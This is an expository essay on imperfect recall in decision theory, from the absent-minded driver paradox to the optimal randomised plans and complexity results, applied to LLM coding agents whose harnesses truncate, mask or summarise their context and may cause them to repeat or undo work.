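# Imperfect recall and rational repetition: when an agent that forgets its own past may repeat or undo what it did

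## Forgetting in decision theory and the absent-minded driver

In decision theory, an agent has imperfect recall if, at some point where it must act, it has forgotten something it once knew or did. For example, late one evening, a man who should take one pill a day can't remember taking today's. He takes the pill so routinely that he probably wouldn't remember it either way, so his lack of memory is almost no evidence that he hasn't taken it. He may take a second pill by mistake or miss the day's dose.

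Software agents can face the same problem. A coding agent is a language model run by a program that lets it work on a codebase. The model can work from only a limited amount of text, so the program eventually has to replace the older part with something shorter. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, cite users who have seen agents then redo finished work or revive approaches they had already rejected. An agent may repeat or undo a step because that is the best it can do with the memory it has. It may also have blundered or lack a settled goal, which is how the behavior looks to someone with the full log. Telling these cases apart requires specifying exactly what information was available to the agent when it acted.

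### Trees, information sets and plans

Game theorists write such an account as a decision tree. Each point in the tree is a situation, each branch is a move by the agent or by chance, and each end point carries a payoff. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, use a small tree that Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call "match nature":

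```
chance goes left (1/2)  -> agent sees this -> stop: 2


-> go on -> [X]  L: 3    R: -6

chance goes right (1/2) -> agent sees this -> stop: 2


-> go on -> [X]  L: -2   R: 4
```

The agent sees which way chance went and then either stops, for a payoff of 2, or goes on. If it goes on it must choose L or R, and by then it has forgotten what it saw. The two points marked X therefore form one information set, a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. The agent knows that it is somewhere in X and may have beliefs about where, but nothing more. (The options have to be the same at every point of an information set, or the menu itself would give the answer away.)

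A plan is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives one action or one lottery over actions for each information set, however many points the set contains. No plan for this tree can therefore prescribe L at the upper X and R at the lower one. A pure plan gives a definite action at every information set. With three information sets and two actions at each, there are eight pure plans, and the best is to stop after left, go on after right, and choose R at X. It yields 2 or 4 with equal chances, so 3 on average. An agent that remembered what it saw could go on in both cases and get 3 or 4, for an average of 3.5. The forgetful agent stops after left, even though going on and choosing L would yield 3, because its plan prescribes R at X, which would yield −6 there.

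An agent with a behavioural strategy chooses its action at random, with a fresh draw each time it reaches an information set. It could instead use a mixed strategy, in which it picks a pure plan at random before the run begins and then follows that plan throughout. Whether the difference matters depends on the agent's memory.

### Perfect recall and three ways of losing it

Not knowing something is different from having forgotten it. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, class a poker player's ignorance of the other players' cards as imperfect information, because the player has never seen them. Imperfect recall covers what the player observed and later forgot. Piccione and Rubinstein give a test that separates the two. The agent's experience at any point where it moves is the sequence of information sets it has passed through and actions it has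 taken, ending with its current information set. The problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. In the tree above, the experience is "saw left, went on, X" at the upper X and "saw right, went on, X" at the lower one. These differ, so the agent has imperfect recall. If it had never seen chance's move, the two experiences would match and it would pass the test, even though it still wouldn't know which way chance had moved.

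An agent with perfect recall remembers, at every decision, everything it knew before and every action it has taken. Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. He also proved that a player with perfect recall can produce the same spreads of outcomes by randomising once at the start as by randomising separately at each decision. This equivalence fails without perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that game theory had traditionally excluded problems with imperfect recall.

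Perfect recall also splits into separate requirements, a result that Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, take from Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*. The agent must not forget what it knew, it must not forget what it did, and its past, present and future must stay in a definite order. An agent can fail any one of these:

- It loses a fact. The agent in the tree above sees "left" and later cannot say which way chance went.
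- It loses its own earlier action. Bob has to submit a move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, and by then he has forgotten which move he submitted.
- It loses track of whether it has acted at all. Bob's coin starts heads up and he decides whether to turn it over; later he sees heads, and cannot tell whether he has yet to decide or has already decided to leave it.

The last of these is absent-mindedness, in which an agent can face the same decision twice in one run and cannot tell the visits apart. In the tree, two points on a single path lie in the same information set. The man with the pills is absent-minded in this sense.

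Both versions of Bob come from *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023). There, an agent is forgetful if it no longer remembers an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, and absent-minded if it cannot remember whether it made the decision. An influence diagram is a graph in which arrows run into each decision from whatever the agent knows when making it. The diagrams for the two Bobs look the same, because both lack an arrow from his earlier decision to his later one. To show the difference, Fox and colleagues add a node for the rule behind each decision. Forgetful Bob has two rules, one for the advance move and one for game day. He can settle on heads for both before he starts, so his moves will agree even though he forgets the first. Absent-minded Bob has a single rule that he uses for both decisions.

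A merely forgetful agent can still carry out the plan "do it at the first opportunity and leave it alone at the second", but an absent-minded agent cannot, because it can't tell the two opportunities apart. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, point out that a player who always knows how many moves the game has had so far cannot be absent-minded, however much else that player has forgotten. Very little information is needed to prevent absent-mindedness, and a pill box with a compartment for each day provides enough. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that their agent cannot use any external device to keep track of what it would otherwise forget. When a real agent can leave itself notes, the decision tree has to include them.

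An agent can have imperfect recall without a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but still cannot work out that he is at the seventeenth. Machines are often made to forget deliberately. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about the people it turned down. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason to apply the theory to machines. Where imperfect recall matters for an AI agent, it is clear what the agent will and will not remember, whereas human memory is hard to represent in a tree because it is hard to predict.

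### The driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example concerns a man who sits in a bar late at night and plans his trip home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. He cannot tell the two intersections apart or remember how many he has passed, and he knows this before he sets out.

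Both intersections lie in one information set, so a pure plan must prescribe the same action at each. If the plan is to exit, he leaves at the first intersection for a payoff of 0. If it is to continue, he passes both for a payoff of 1. Getting home would require him to continue and then exit, which no pure plan can prescribe. The best pure plan he can make at the bar is therefore to continue, and he follows it correctly when he continues a second time with no memory of the first.

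Now he reaches an intersection. His plan takes him through both of them, so it seems reasonable to give each a probability of one half. If he exits here, he can expect

½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2,

whereas continuing brings him to the motel from either intersection, for a payoff of 1. So it looks as though he should drop the plan he made at the bar. Yet he has learned nothing, because he knew at the bar that he would reach an intersection, and he wants exactly what he wanted then. Piccione and Rubinstein stress how odd this is. When a good plan stops looking good halfway through, the usual explanation is that the agent's tastes have shifted or that it has learned something about how chance moved, and neither has happened to the driver.

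Further reasoning does not settle his choice. If he decides that he is someone who exits at intersections, he would have exited at the first one, so this must be the first, where he ought to continue. But if he decides that he is someone who continues, he is again equally likely to be at either intersection, and exiting again looks worth 2. A driver who acts on that figure will exit at the first intersection, because he cannot tell it from the second, and will end up in the disastrous area every time.

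Two principles conflict here, and both are hard to give up. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when carrying it out, unless their information or preferences have changed, which supports continuing. The second is that an agent should maximise expected payoff at every decision, given its current beliefs, which supports exiting.

The example drew a symposium of conflicting replies. Some of the critics took little interest in the version with pure plans, since a driver who can toss a coin at each intersection will sometimes get home and can achieve an expected payoff above 1. Piccione and Rubinstein answer in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that the pure version shows the puzzle in its strongest form. Rationality, they argue, concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, and it is not at all obvious that the set will include a randomising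 device. That seems right as far as it goes, since a definition of rational choice should also cover agents who cannot randomise.

### One agent as a team

An older view of such an agent makes its behaviour seem less peculiar. Piccione and Rubinstein credit it to John Isbell, who in 1957 treated the decision maker as an organisation whose members all want the same thing and act on different occasions. The members cannot communicate properly, or the organisation has to keep their instructions simple. The decision maker's plan is the full set of these instructions.

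The "match nature" tree fits this reading well. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a battlefield on which one officer can see the enemy and the officer in charge of the artillery cannot. The field officer decides whether to stop or go on, and the artillery officer makes the decision at X. They also warn that an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position may still be able to send the order to fire, just as a person who cannot memorise a long report may be able to remember its conclusion. If the conclusion gets through, the two situations at X can be told apart, and the tree needs to be redrawn.

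Carminati and colleagues have since made the correspondence exact for games between two sides where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their teams may agree on anything beforehand but cannot talk during play, like partners in bridge. Merging the members of such a team into one player produces a player with imperfect recall, who "forgets" at one member's turn what another member saw. Conversely, assigning each of a forgetful player's information sets to a different person, and giving them all a share of the payoff, produces a team. The proof assumes that players always know how many moves have been made, so it covers forgotten facts and forgotten actions but not absent-mindedness.

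For the driver, the team has to be two people, one at each intersection, who don't know which intersection they are at and who must follow the same instructions. Itzhak Gilboa, one of the respondents in 1997, proposed treating the driver as two independent agents who are equally likely to be called on first. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues. The pair gets 0 if the agent who exits comes first and 4 if that agent comes second, for an average of 2. A single driver following one rule can't achieve that average this way, which is why the two people must share the same instructions.

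The same reasoning applies to the pills. If two carers who cannot reach each other both follow a note on the fridge that says "if in doubt, give the pill", and the patient gets two pills, neither carer has misjudged anything. Any complaint has to be about the note, which should be compared with the other notes the household could have left for two people in that position.

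## What a language-model agent remembers at each step

At each step, a language model working as an agent has only its context, which is the text it receives for that step, and what it learned in training. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes every request to the model self-contained, so each request has to include whatever the model should know about the work so far.

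The program that assembles this text is called the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to its coding agent, uses the term for the software that surrounds a model, gives it tools and controls its input. Two agents built on the same model can therefore remember different things if their harnesses differ.

### How the context grows

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness runs two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop waits for a message from the user and adds it to the context, a text that already holds standing instructions and descriptions of the tools. The inner loop sends the context to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, a request to run a command or open a file, the harness carries it out, adds the call and its result to the context, and sends the context back. The inner loop ends when the model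 replies without calling a tool. For example, if a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file, the model may call tools to read the file, then change line 42, then run the tests. When it makes the third call, its context includes the first two calls and their results.

In Codex, each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Bolin explains that this lets OpenAI reuse earlier computation. It also gives the agent perfect recall, because every context contains all the earlier contexts and every action in between. Some harnesses drop the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a guide for developers, describes a setting that removes this reasoning from all earlier turns. An agent can then have a full list of its actions but no record of why it took them.

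The text can't grow forever, because a model's context window limits how much it can process in one call. Many Claude models now accept a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Models also reason less well as the context gets longer, so harnesses often shorten it before it reaches the limit. Claude Code still saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's disk, so the harness could in principle write a fresh summary of the whole log for every request. But Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Harnesses instead shorten the context once and continue from the result.

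### How earlier steps drop out

The crudest method is truncation, which deletes whole messages, usually the oldest. OpenAI's Assistants API has offered a setting that keeps only a chosen number of recent messages. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two drastic versions on agents that search for information. When the context fills 30% of the window, one version keeps only the last three turns and the other deletes the agent's entire history.

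Masking removes the results of old tool calls and leaves a placeholder. By default, Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and leaves the older calls visible, so the agent can see that it opened a file but not what was in it. Developers can also clear the details of the calls. In *Context engineering*, He (2026) recommends masking material that the agent can fetch again and expects the agent to repeat the call if it needs the data, so an agent that rereads a file after masking is working as intended.

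In the most common method, a model summarises the older text and the harness replaces that text with the summary. One of Anthropic's default prompts asks for the state of the work, the next steps, and any approaches that failed; its stated aim is to prevent duplicate work. If a tool call is still waiting for its result when the summary begins, the software deletes the call, and Claude issues it again if it still needs to. To recover some of the lost detail, Claude Code rereads up to five recently modified files after a summary, though it restores only the path of a file longer than 5,000 tokens. With the newer options in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can choose when to summarise and can keep the latest turns word for word.

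OpenAI offers a form of compaction that produces an encrypted item, which people are not meant to read. This makes the agent's behaviour harder to judge, because even someone with the full log can't see what information the agent still had after compaction.

On a long job the harness has to compact again, and the new summary draws on the old one. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, this happens in Codex, Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode, among others. All four use model-written summaries. Codex and Gemini CLI use only those, while Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as compressing large tool outputs, and OpenCode can also remove old tool outputs. Codex displays a warning that accuracy may decline after several compactions.

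A new session loses more because Claude Code starts it without the earlier conversation. It loads a file of standing instructions and the first part of a file of notes that Claude saved (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes). A subagent, a helper with its own context, returns only a summary to the main agent. The main agent never saw the details, so it has imperfect information, not imperfect recall.

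### Contexts as information sets

Let *h* be a history, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far, and let *C(h)* be the context that the harness builds from it. If *C(h) = C(h′)*, the model receives the same text in both histories and cannot tell them apart, so in decision theory they belong to the same information set. The theory also requires the agent to have the same available actions at every point in the set, and it does, because identical contexts contain the same tool descriptions.

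For each context, the model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, and the system draws one. These probabilities make up a behavioural strategy, so the agent may act differently when the same context recurs. If the output is deterministic, the agent has a pure plan, which specifies an output for every context the agent could receive. The to-do list that a coding agent may write for itself is not a plan in this sense, because it is just part of some of those contexts.

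Suppose an agent has to run a script that raises every price in a shop's catalogue by 5%, and has to do so exactly once. With a full record, its context after running the script might be:

```
Task: raise all prices by 5%, once, using raise.py
Step 1: ran raise.py. Result: 412 prices raised
Step 2:
```

If the agent runs the script again here, forgetting can't be the excuse. After masking, the context might be:

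```
Task: raise all prices by 5%, once, using raise.py
Step 1: ran raise.py. Result: [removed]
Step 2:
```

The agent is now forgetful, because its context is the same whether the script worked or crashed. But no single run can include both outcomes, and the step number shows that the first step is over, so the agent is not absent-minded. It can still follow a plan such as "run the script at step 1 and check the prices at step 2".

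Absent-mindedness requires a harsher harness, one that deletes the record of the first step altogether:

```
Task: raise all prices by 5%, once, using raise.py
Next step:
```

Like the man with the pills, the agent receives this same context before and after it runs the script. One version of truncation, in which Li and colleagues deleted the entire history, is close to a real example. Unless the harness marks the deletion, the agent is left with only the question it started with. A deterministic agent whose tools kept returning the same results would then repeat the same work until the harness stopped it.

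In the last case the agent has run the script, but the summary is wrong:

```
Task: raise all prices by 5%, once, using raise.py
Summary of work so far: raise.py has not been run
Next step:
```

An agent that believes a faulty summary is misinformed, and the standard model of imperfect recall doesn't cover it. In that model the agent always considers the real situation possible, but this agent has ruled it out. A theorist could add histories with faulty summaries to the information set and work out how far the agent should trust what it reads, but that would describe a more cautious agent than one that simply believes its summary.

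Summaries of an agent's history can be false. Woolford and Suzuki took a session in which a coding agent had decided to fix a copying problem by wrapping the host program's own copy function, and restarted it 35 times from just before its history was summarised. In 26 runs, the summariser flatly wrote that the approach was impossible. One agent then wrote that it had "confirmed" part of this earlier, taking the summariser's mistake for its own finding. Several others rechecked the code and found that the summary was wrong, so a false summary does not always produce a false belief.

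### Where the translation strains

Real contexts are rarely identical to the letter. Timestamps change, and a model seldom words a summary the same way twice. Strict absent-mindedness is therefore rare, but a difference helps the agent only if it carries information about where the agent is. If a context *c* is as likely on the first visit as on the second,

P(*c* | first visit) = P(*c* | second visit),

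then seeing *c* should leave the agent's beliefs about which visit this is unchanged. A clock reading of 14:07 is no help to an agent that doesn't know when it started. Pi, the harness that Woolford and Suzuki used, opens every compacted context with a notice that compaction has taken place. From the notice an agent can tell that it is no longer at the beginning, but not whether this is the second compaction or the fifth.

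Even an uninformative difference in the input can change what the model does. A deterministic model may, for no good reason, run the script at 14:07 but not at 14:32, and an observer might mistake this for randomising.

The theory also assumes that an agent uses everything its information set gives it, which language models don't always do. In five of the runs with Pi's summaries, the agent found that it had access to the object it needed for its original approach, but kept insisting that the approach was impossible. The context therefore sets only an upper limit on what the agent knows about its run. An agent that repeats a step whose record is still in its context does not have imperfect recall in the sense used here, though an observer might say that it forgot.

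Unlike the absent-minded driver, a coding agent can often check a log, though this takes time and tokens. Woolford and Suzuki gave some of their agents a tool for searching the full record of the session. The agents used it in 26 of 35 runs, making 37 searches, 29 for exact tool output and eight about the design or earlier decisions. One agent that had the tool named the question it had been working on before compaction, then pieced together an answer from what was left in its context and reached a different conclusion. The decision tree for agents with such a tool needs an extra branch for checking the record, and whether to take it depends on how much harm a mistaken repeat would do. Some agents can also save notes before they lose information. For example, Anthropic can have Claude warned that old results are about to be removed, so that it can save what matters to a file.

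### Choosing what to keep before the question arrives

Like Isbell, Tirmazi and colleagues treat a forgetful agent as a team in their formal model of a single compaction. The first player, the condenser, sees the whole history and writes a message of limited length. The second, the interpreter, receives the message and a question about the history, and must answer from the message alone. The condenser must finish before the question arrives. In one version of the game, it can only pick items to keep, as truncation and masking do. In the other, it can write anything that fits, as a summariser does.

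Computer scientists already knew the second version as one-way communication. Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob only one message, without knowing the question. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest context that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob answer with errors below that rate. Known lower limits on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to every method of compaction, however good the model that writes the summary.

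Suppose an agent has listed a project's *N* external software packages, and after compaction the user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The flaw list could name any package, so the context must identify all *N* exactly. If there are *U* possible packages, this takes at least *N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits. When *U* is far larger than *N*, this is about as much space as the uncompressed list needs.

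"Have I already done this?" is a question of the same kind, about the set of past actions. An agent needs roughly the whole list to answer it without error for any possible action, but it can save a lot of space by accepting some errors. A Bloom filter is a compact table that never misses an item on the list but sometimes reports an item that isn't there. It needs about 1.44 log₂(1/ε) bits per item, where ε is the rate of these false alarms. For a thousand past actions and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that is about 9,600 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes. An agent that relied on the filter would never repeat a recorded action, but would wrongly skip about one new action in a hundred.

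Writing a new message can also take less memory than keeping a selection of the original items. If the agent must later report exactly which of 1,024 possible items were present, a message that records yes or no for each takes 1,024 bits. The proof shows that a method that can only keep items needs a budget of 10,240 bits.

A model-written summary may keep much less information than its size allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, had Anthropic's service compact the context, and then asked whether particular addresses had been on the list. The compaction prompt included a warning that such questions would follow. In three trials of 200 questions, half of them about addresses on the list, the error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size would have erred on about a third of the questions. The model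 erred on only 2% when it had the full list in context, so compaction caused the loss. The summaries described the list in general terms, mentioning its many phishing pages and Canadian hockey sites, for example. Thousands of arbitrary strings are hard to summarize in prose, and the result doesn't show that a summary would lose the few decisions that matter most in a coding session.

The theorem covers only one compaction, and how errors build up over several is still an open problem. A summary made only from an earlier summary cannot restore what the earlier one lost.

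A harness can reduce the damage by compacting when the agent is least likely to need the details again. At regular intervals, Li and colleagues' harness gives the model a short checklist and lets it decide whether to compact or continue. The model should compact when it has settled part of the task, and wait if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It also has to quote evidence from its own work. In one search task, an agent had to combine four facts to identify the "Medusa mushroom". When the harness summarized at fixed intervals, the agent lost facts it had already verified and guessed "Morel Mushroom". It kept all four facts when the summaries were timed by the checklist.

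On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a small Qwen model changed its answer from wrong to right 1,486 times after summaries at fixed intervals, and from right to wrong 1,009 times. It solved 41.4% of the problems with these summaries and 45.5% with the checklist, using a similar number of tokens. If the harness could have skipped every summary that came when the current answer was already right, the score would have been 52.9%. When models had a tool for compacting their own context but no checklist, some used the tool at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it at all.

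## The best plan for an agent that will forget

Once a tree shows what the agent will know at each decision, the next step is to find its best plan, the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before the run begins. It is fairer to compare a forgetful agent's choices with this plan than with the choices of someone who has the full log. The calculation takes a few lines for the absent-minded driver, but larger problems may be too hard even for a computer.

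### The driver's best plan

At the bar, the driver cannot plan to continue once and then exit. But he can plan to leave each choice to chance, by tossing a coin or rolling a die whenever he comes to an intersection. Let *p* be the probability that he continues. He gets home if he continues and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, which has probability *p*². His expected payoff is

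4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This curve peaks at *p* = 2/3, where its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero and the payoff is 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that even a fair coin gives him 1.25, while the best pure plan gives him 1.

| Plan | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One coin toss at the bar, then always continue or always exit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
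| A fresh coin toss at each intersection | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1.33 |
| Full memory: continue, then exit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A driver who follows the best plan gets home on only two nights in nine, and on one night in three he ends up in the disastrous area. Someone who saw only one night would often mistake his good plan for a blunder. He doesn't need to get the odds exactly right, since any probability *p* of continuing between 1/3 and 1 does better on average than always continuing.

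A single coin toss at the bar doesn't help the driver, because he then either exits at the first intersection or drives past both. Nobody acting alone can gain from one random draw at the outset, with or without a good memory, because the expected payoff of such a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the pure plans it draws from. An average can't be higher than the highest of them. The driver would also have to remember how the coin fell. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because an agent that can coordinate its separate decisions through one draw has a form of memory.

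Against an opponent, a forgetful agent can benefit from a single random draw made at the outset. In an example from the same paper, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree. If she always picks left, the goalkeeper can always dive left, and if she tosses a coin for each choice, her choices differ half the time. A single toss that settled both choices would avoid both problems. Without it, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of plans from which no player can gain by switching alone).

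### Why chance helps only some forgetful agents

The driver benefits from randomising because he is absent-minded. An agent that acts alone and merely forgets facts or actions never needs to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell and give a short proof.

Take one information set and hold the plan fixed everywhere else. Without absent-mindedness, a run passes through the set at most once, so the probability of reaching any end point includes the choice made there at most once. The expected payoff therefore has the form

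b₁γ₁ + b₂γ₂ + … + γ,

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the probabilities of the available actions, and the γs do not depend on them. Apart from the constant γ, this is a weighted average. The agent loses nothing if it puts all the weight on the action with the largest coefficient. It can then do the same at the next information set, and the next, until no randomness remains and it has a pure plan at least as good as the random one it started with.

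In the "match nature" tree, for example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at all three information sets expects 0.875. Always choosing L at X raises this to 1.25, then always going on after left raises it to 1.5, and then always stopping after right raises it to 2.5. The resulting pure plan is better than the coin tosses, as the proof implies. But the best plan yields 3, and to reach it the agent would have to change all three choices together. Changing only the choice at X would lower its payoff to −2. The proof shows that some pure plan is best, but improving one decision at a time may not find it.

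With absent-mindedness, the earlier argument fails because a run can pass through the same information set more than once. The driver's choice enters his payoff twice, which produces the *p*² term and lets the payoff peak at a probability between 0 and 1. A payoff linear in *p* could not peak there. More generally, in any tree where a run can visit the same information set twice, consider a run on which the agent acts differently on the two visits. Suppose that run pays 1 and every other run pays 0. A pure plan prescribes the same action on both visits, so it can never follow this run. Any plan that gives every action some probability will sometimes follow it, and so has a higher expected payoff.

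This proves that randomizing helps for some payoffs, but many absent-minded agents gain nothing from it. If getting home were worth 2 or less to the driver instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, his best plan would be to drive past both exits every time.

Tewolde and colleagues give a practical case where randomizing does help in their 2023 paper on single-player games. A company installs a system that recommends content on many people's phones, and for a day the phones can't communicate with the company. The company wants to use that day to learn what people like. If every copy of the system follows the same fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the company learns very little. With a random rule, the copies show different content without coordinating.

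### Fixed rules and endless loops

In tasks that go on indefinitely, a fixed rule can hurt an agent much more than it hurts the driver. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns from the rewards its actions bring, studied this in the 1990s using partially observable Markov decision processes. In these models, the agent can't see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation that may fit several states, and its action brings a payoff and may change the state. Under a memoryless policy, the agent chooses each action from the current observation alone, so the policy is a plan for an agent whose information sets are its observations.

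*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a world with two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, action B earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the second. In the second, action A earns R and moves it back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always chooses the same action earns R at most once, then stays in one state and loses R at every step after that.

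An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step averages zero. If each payoff counts for 10% less than the one before, the best fixed rule is worth −8R in total, tossing the coin is worth 0, and seeing the state is worth 10R. Alternating between A and B would be nearly as good as seeing the state, since it makes at most one mistake and then earns R every time. But an agent can alternate only if it remembers its last action or knows whether the step is odd or even.

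*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), gives a more everyday example. An agent leaves an office to find a printer and may end up in either of two hallways that look the same to it but require different moves. If it always makes the same move there, it sometimes gets stuck forever, so the average number of steps to the printer is infinite. The best random rule is to go east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59, and west otherwise.

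A deterministic coding agent can get stuck in the same way if its harness keeps deleting its whole history. A fixed rule and an unchanged context are enough to produce the loop, even if no single step is a mistake. A model that does something else with probability *q* on each visit will break out after 1/*q* visits on average. If *q* is 0.1, the average is ten visits, but the model still has a 12% chance of being in the loop after 20.

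Sampling a language model's output supplies draws of this kind. They may not help much, since a model that repeats the step with probability 0.999 needs a thousand visits on average to do something else. Sampling also supplies no fresh draws if a harness resets the random number generator to the same starting value before every call. The same context then produces the same output each time, so the plan is in effect a pure one. A random rule will also sometimes make an agent abandon something that was working.

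A tiny amount of memory can help an agent far more than randomizing with well-chosen odds. *Learning Policies with External Memory* includes a loading and unloading task that an agent can solve with one bit of external memory. One bit would also be enough for the driver, who could get home every night if he flipped a dashboard switch at the first intersection. The same paper notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partly observed tasks, so the two-state world shows how badly such policies can do but is little evidence of how often they do that badly.

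### How hard the best plan is to find

With perfect recall, the time a computer needs to find an agent's best plan grows only moderately with the size of the tree. Imperfect recall removes this guarantee. In every tree, as in the driver's, the payoff is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that a tree can also be built for any polynomial. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the possible probabilities.

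Even deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The problem is NP-hard even for trees with only one information set and at most three moves in a run. Under standard assumptions, finding a close approximation is also hard. Without absent-mindedness, the problem is still NP-hard, even if the agent has only two actions at each information set and no run is longer than four moves.

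The printer example also shows that the best probabilities can be irrational, so a computer can't write them out in full. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) collect results for both exact and approximate versions of the problem. With several players, it is hard even to decide whether the game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. For memoryless policies, Kaelbling and colleagues report Littman's 1994 proof that finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard, and add that finding the best random rule is no easier.

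Some kinds of forgetting are much easier to plan for. If a tree has no chance moves and no absent-mindedness, the agent can pick the end point it likes best and prescribe the path to it. Planning is also easier under A-loss recall, in which every gap in the agent's memory comes from forgetting what it did, not where it acted. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) found a way to bring more problems into this class by reordering the moves.

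Their running example is a team of two, Alice and Bob, who each choose a side of a coin after a die roll. They win by matching if the number is even and by not matching if it is odd. In one version, Alice learns roughly what the number is, and Bob, who chooses after her, learns nothing. Treated as a single agent, the team knows something about the die at Alice's turn and has forgotten it by Bob's, so this is not A-loss recall. But Bob's choice can't depend on anything Alice saw or did, so he can go first instead. The team then has nothing to forget except Bob's choice, and the problem becomes easy. Changing the order doesn't affect the payoffs because the probability of each run is a product, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

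Gimbert and colleagues prove that any problem without absent-mindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall. In the worst case the new tree is exponentially larger, so the problem remains hard to solve because of its size.

These are worst-case results, and they don't make small problems hard. On a long job, though, an observer may be unable to compute the best plan, and it would be odd to criticise a forgetful agent for failing to find it. The observer can still ask whether a simple rule that needs no more memory would have done better, just as the household with the pills could compare one note on the fridge with another.

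### What memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures what an agent loses by forgetting. For an agent acting alone, the value of recall is its best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by its best expected payoff without it. The driver's best expected payoff is 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without it, so the value of recall is 3.

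The forgetful agent is compared with one that remembers everything it once knew and did but has no other information. In one example, the best plan is worth 2/3 to the forgetful agent and 3/2 to the one that remembers. An agent that could also see a chance move hidden from the other two would get 2, but the extra 1/2 comes from new information, so it doesn't count towards the value of recall.

If a tree has no chance moves and no absent-mindedness, the value of recall is exactly 1. The agent can settle every move in advance, as forgetful Bob could, so it doesn't need to remember its past moves.

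Berker and colleagues bound the effect of absent-mindedness by asking how easily a forgetful agent could reach a particular end point by luck. If the path requires some action on *k* of the *n* visits to an information set, the agent can take that action with probability *k*/*n* on each visit. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives a coefficient α. In a tree without chance moves, the value of recall is at most 1/α, where α is calculated for the end point with the highest payoff. The driver's way home requires one "continue" and one "exit" in two visits, so α is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the bound is 4. The actual value of recall is lower because the forgetful driver sometimes ends up at the motel, which is still worth something.

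The bound is exact for Lenny, a man whose memory resets after every move. He earns 1 if he plays L for the first half of the rounds and R for the second half, but any wrong move ends the game and he earns nothing. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ over *n* rounds. With ten rounds, his expected payoff would be 1,024 times higher if he could remember his moves.

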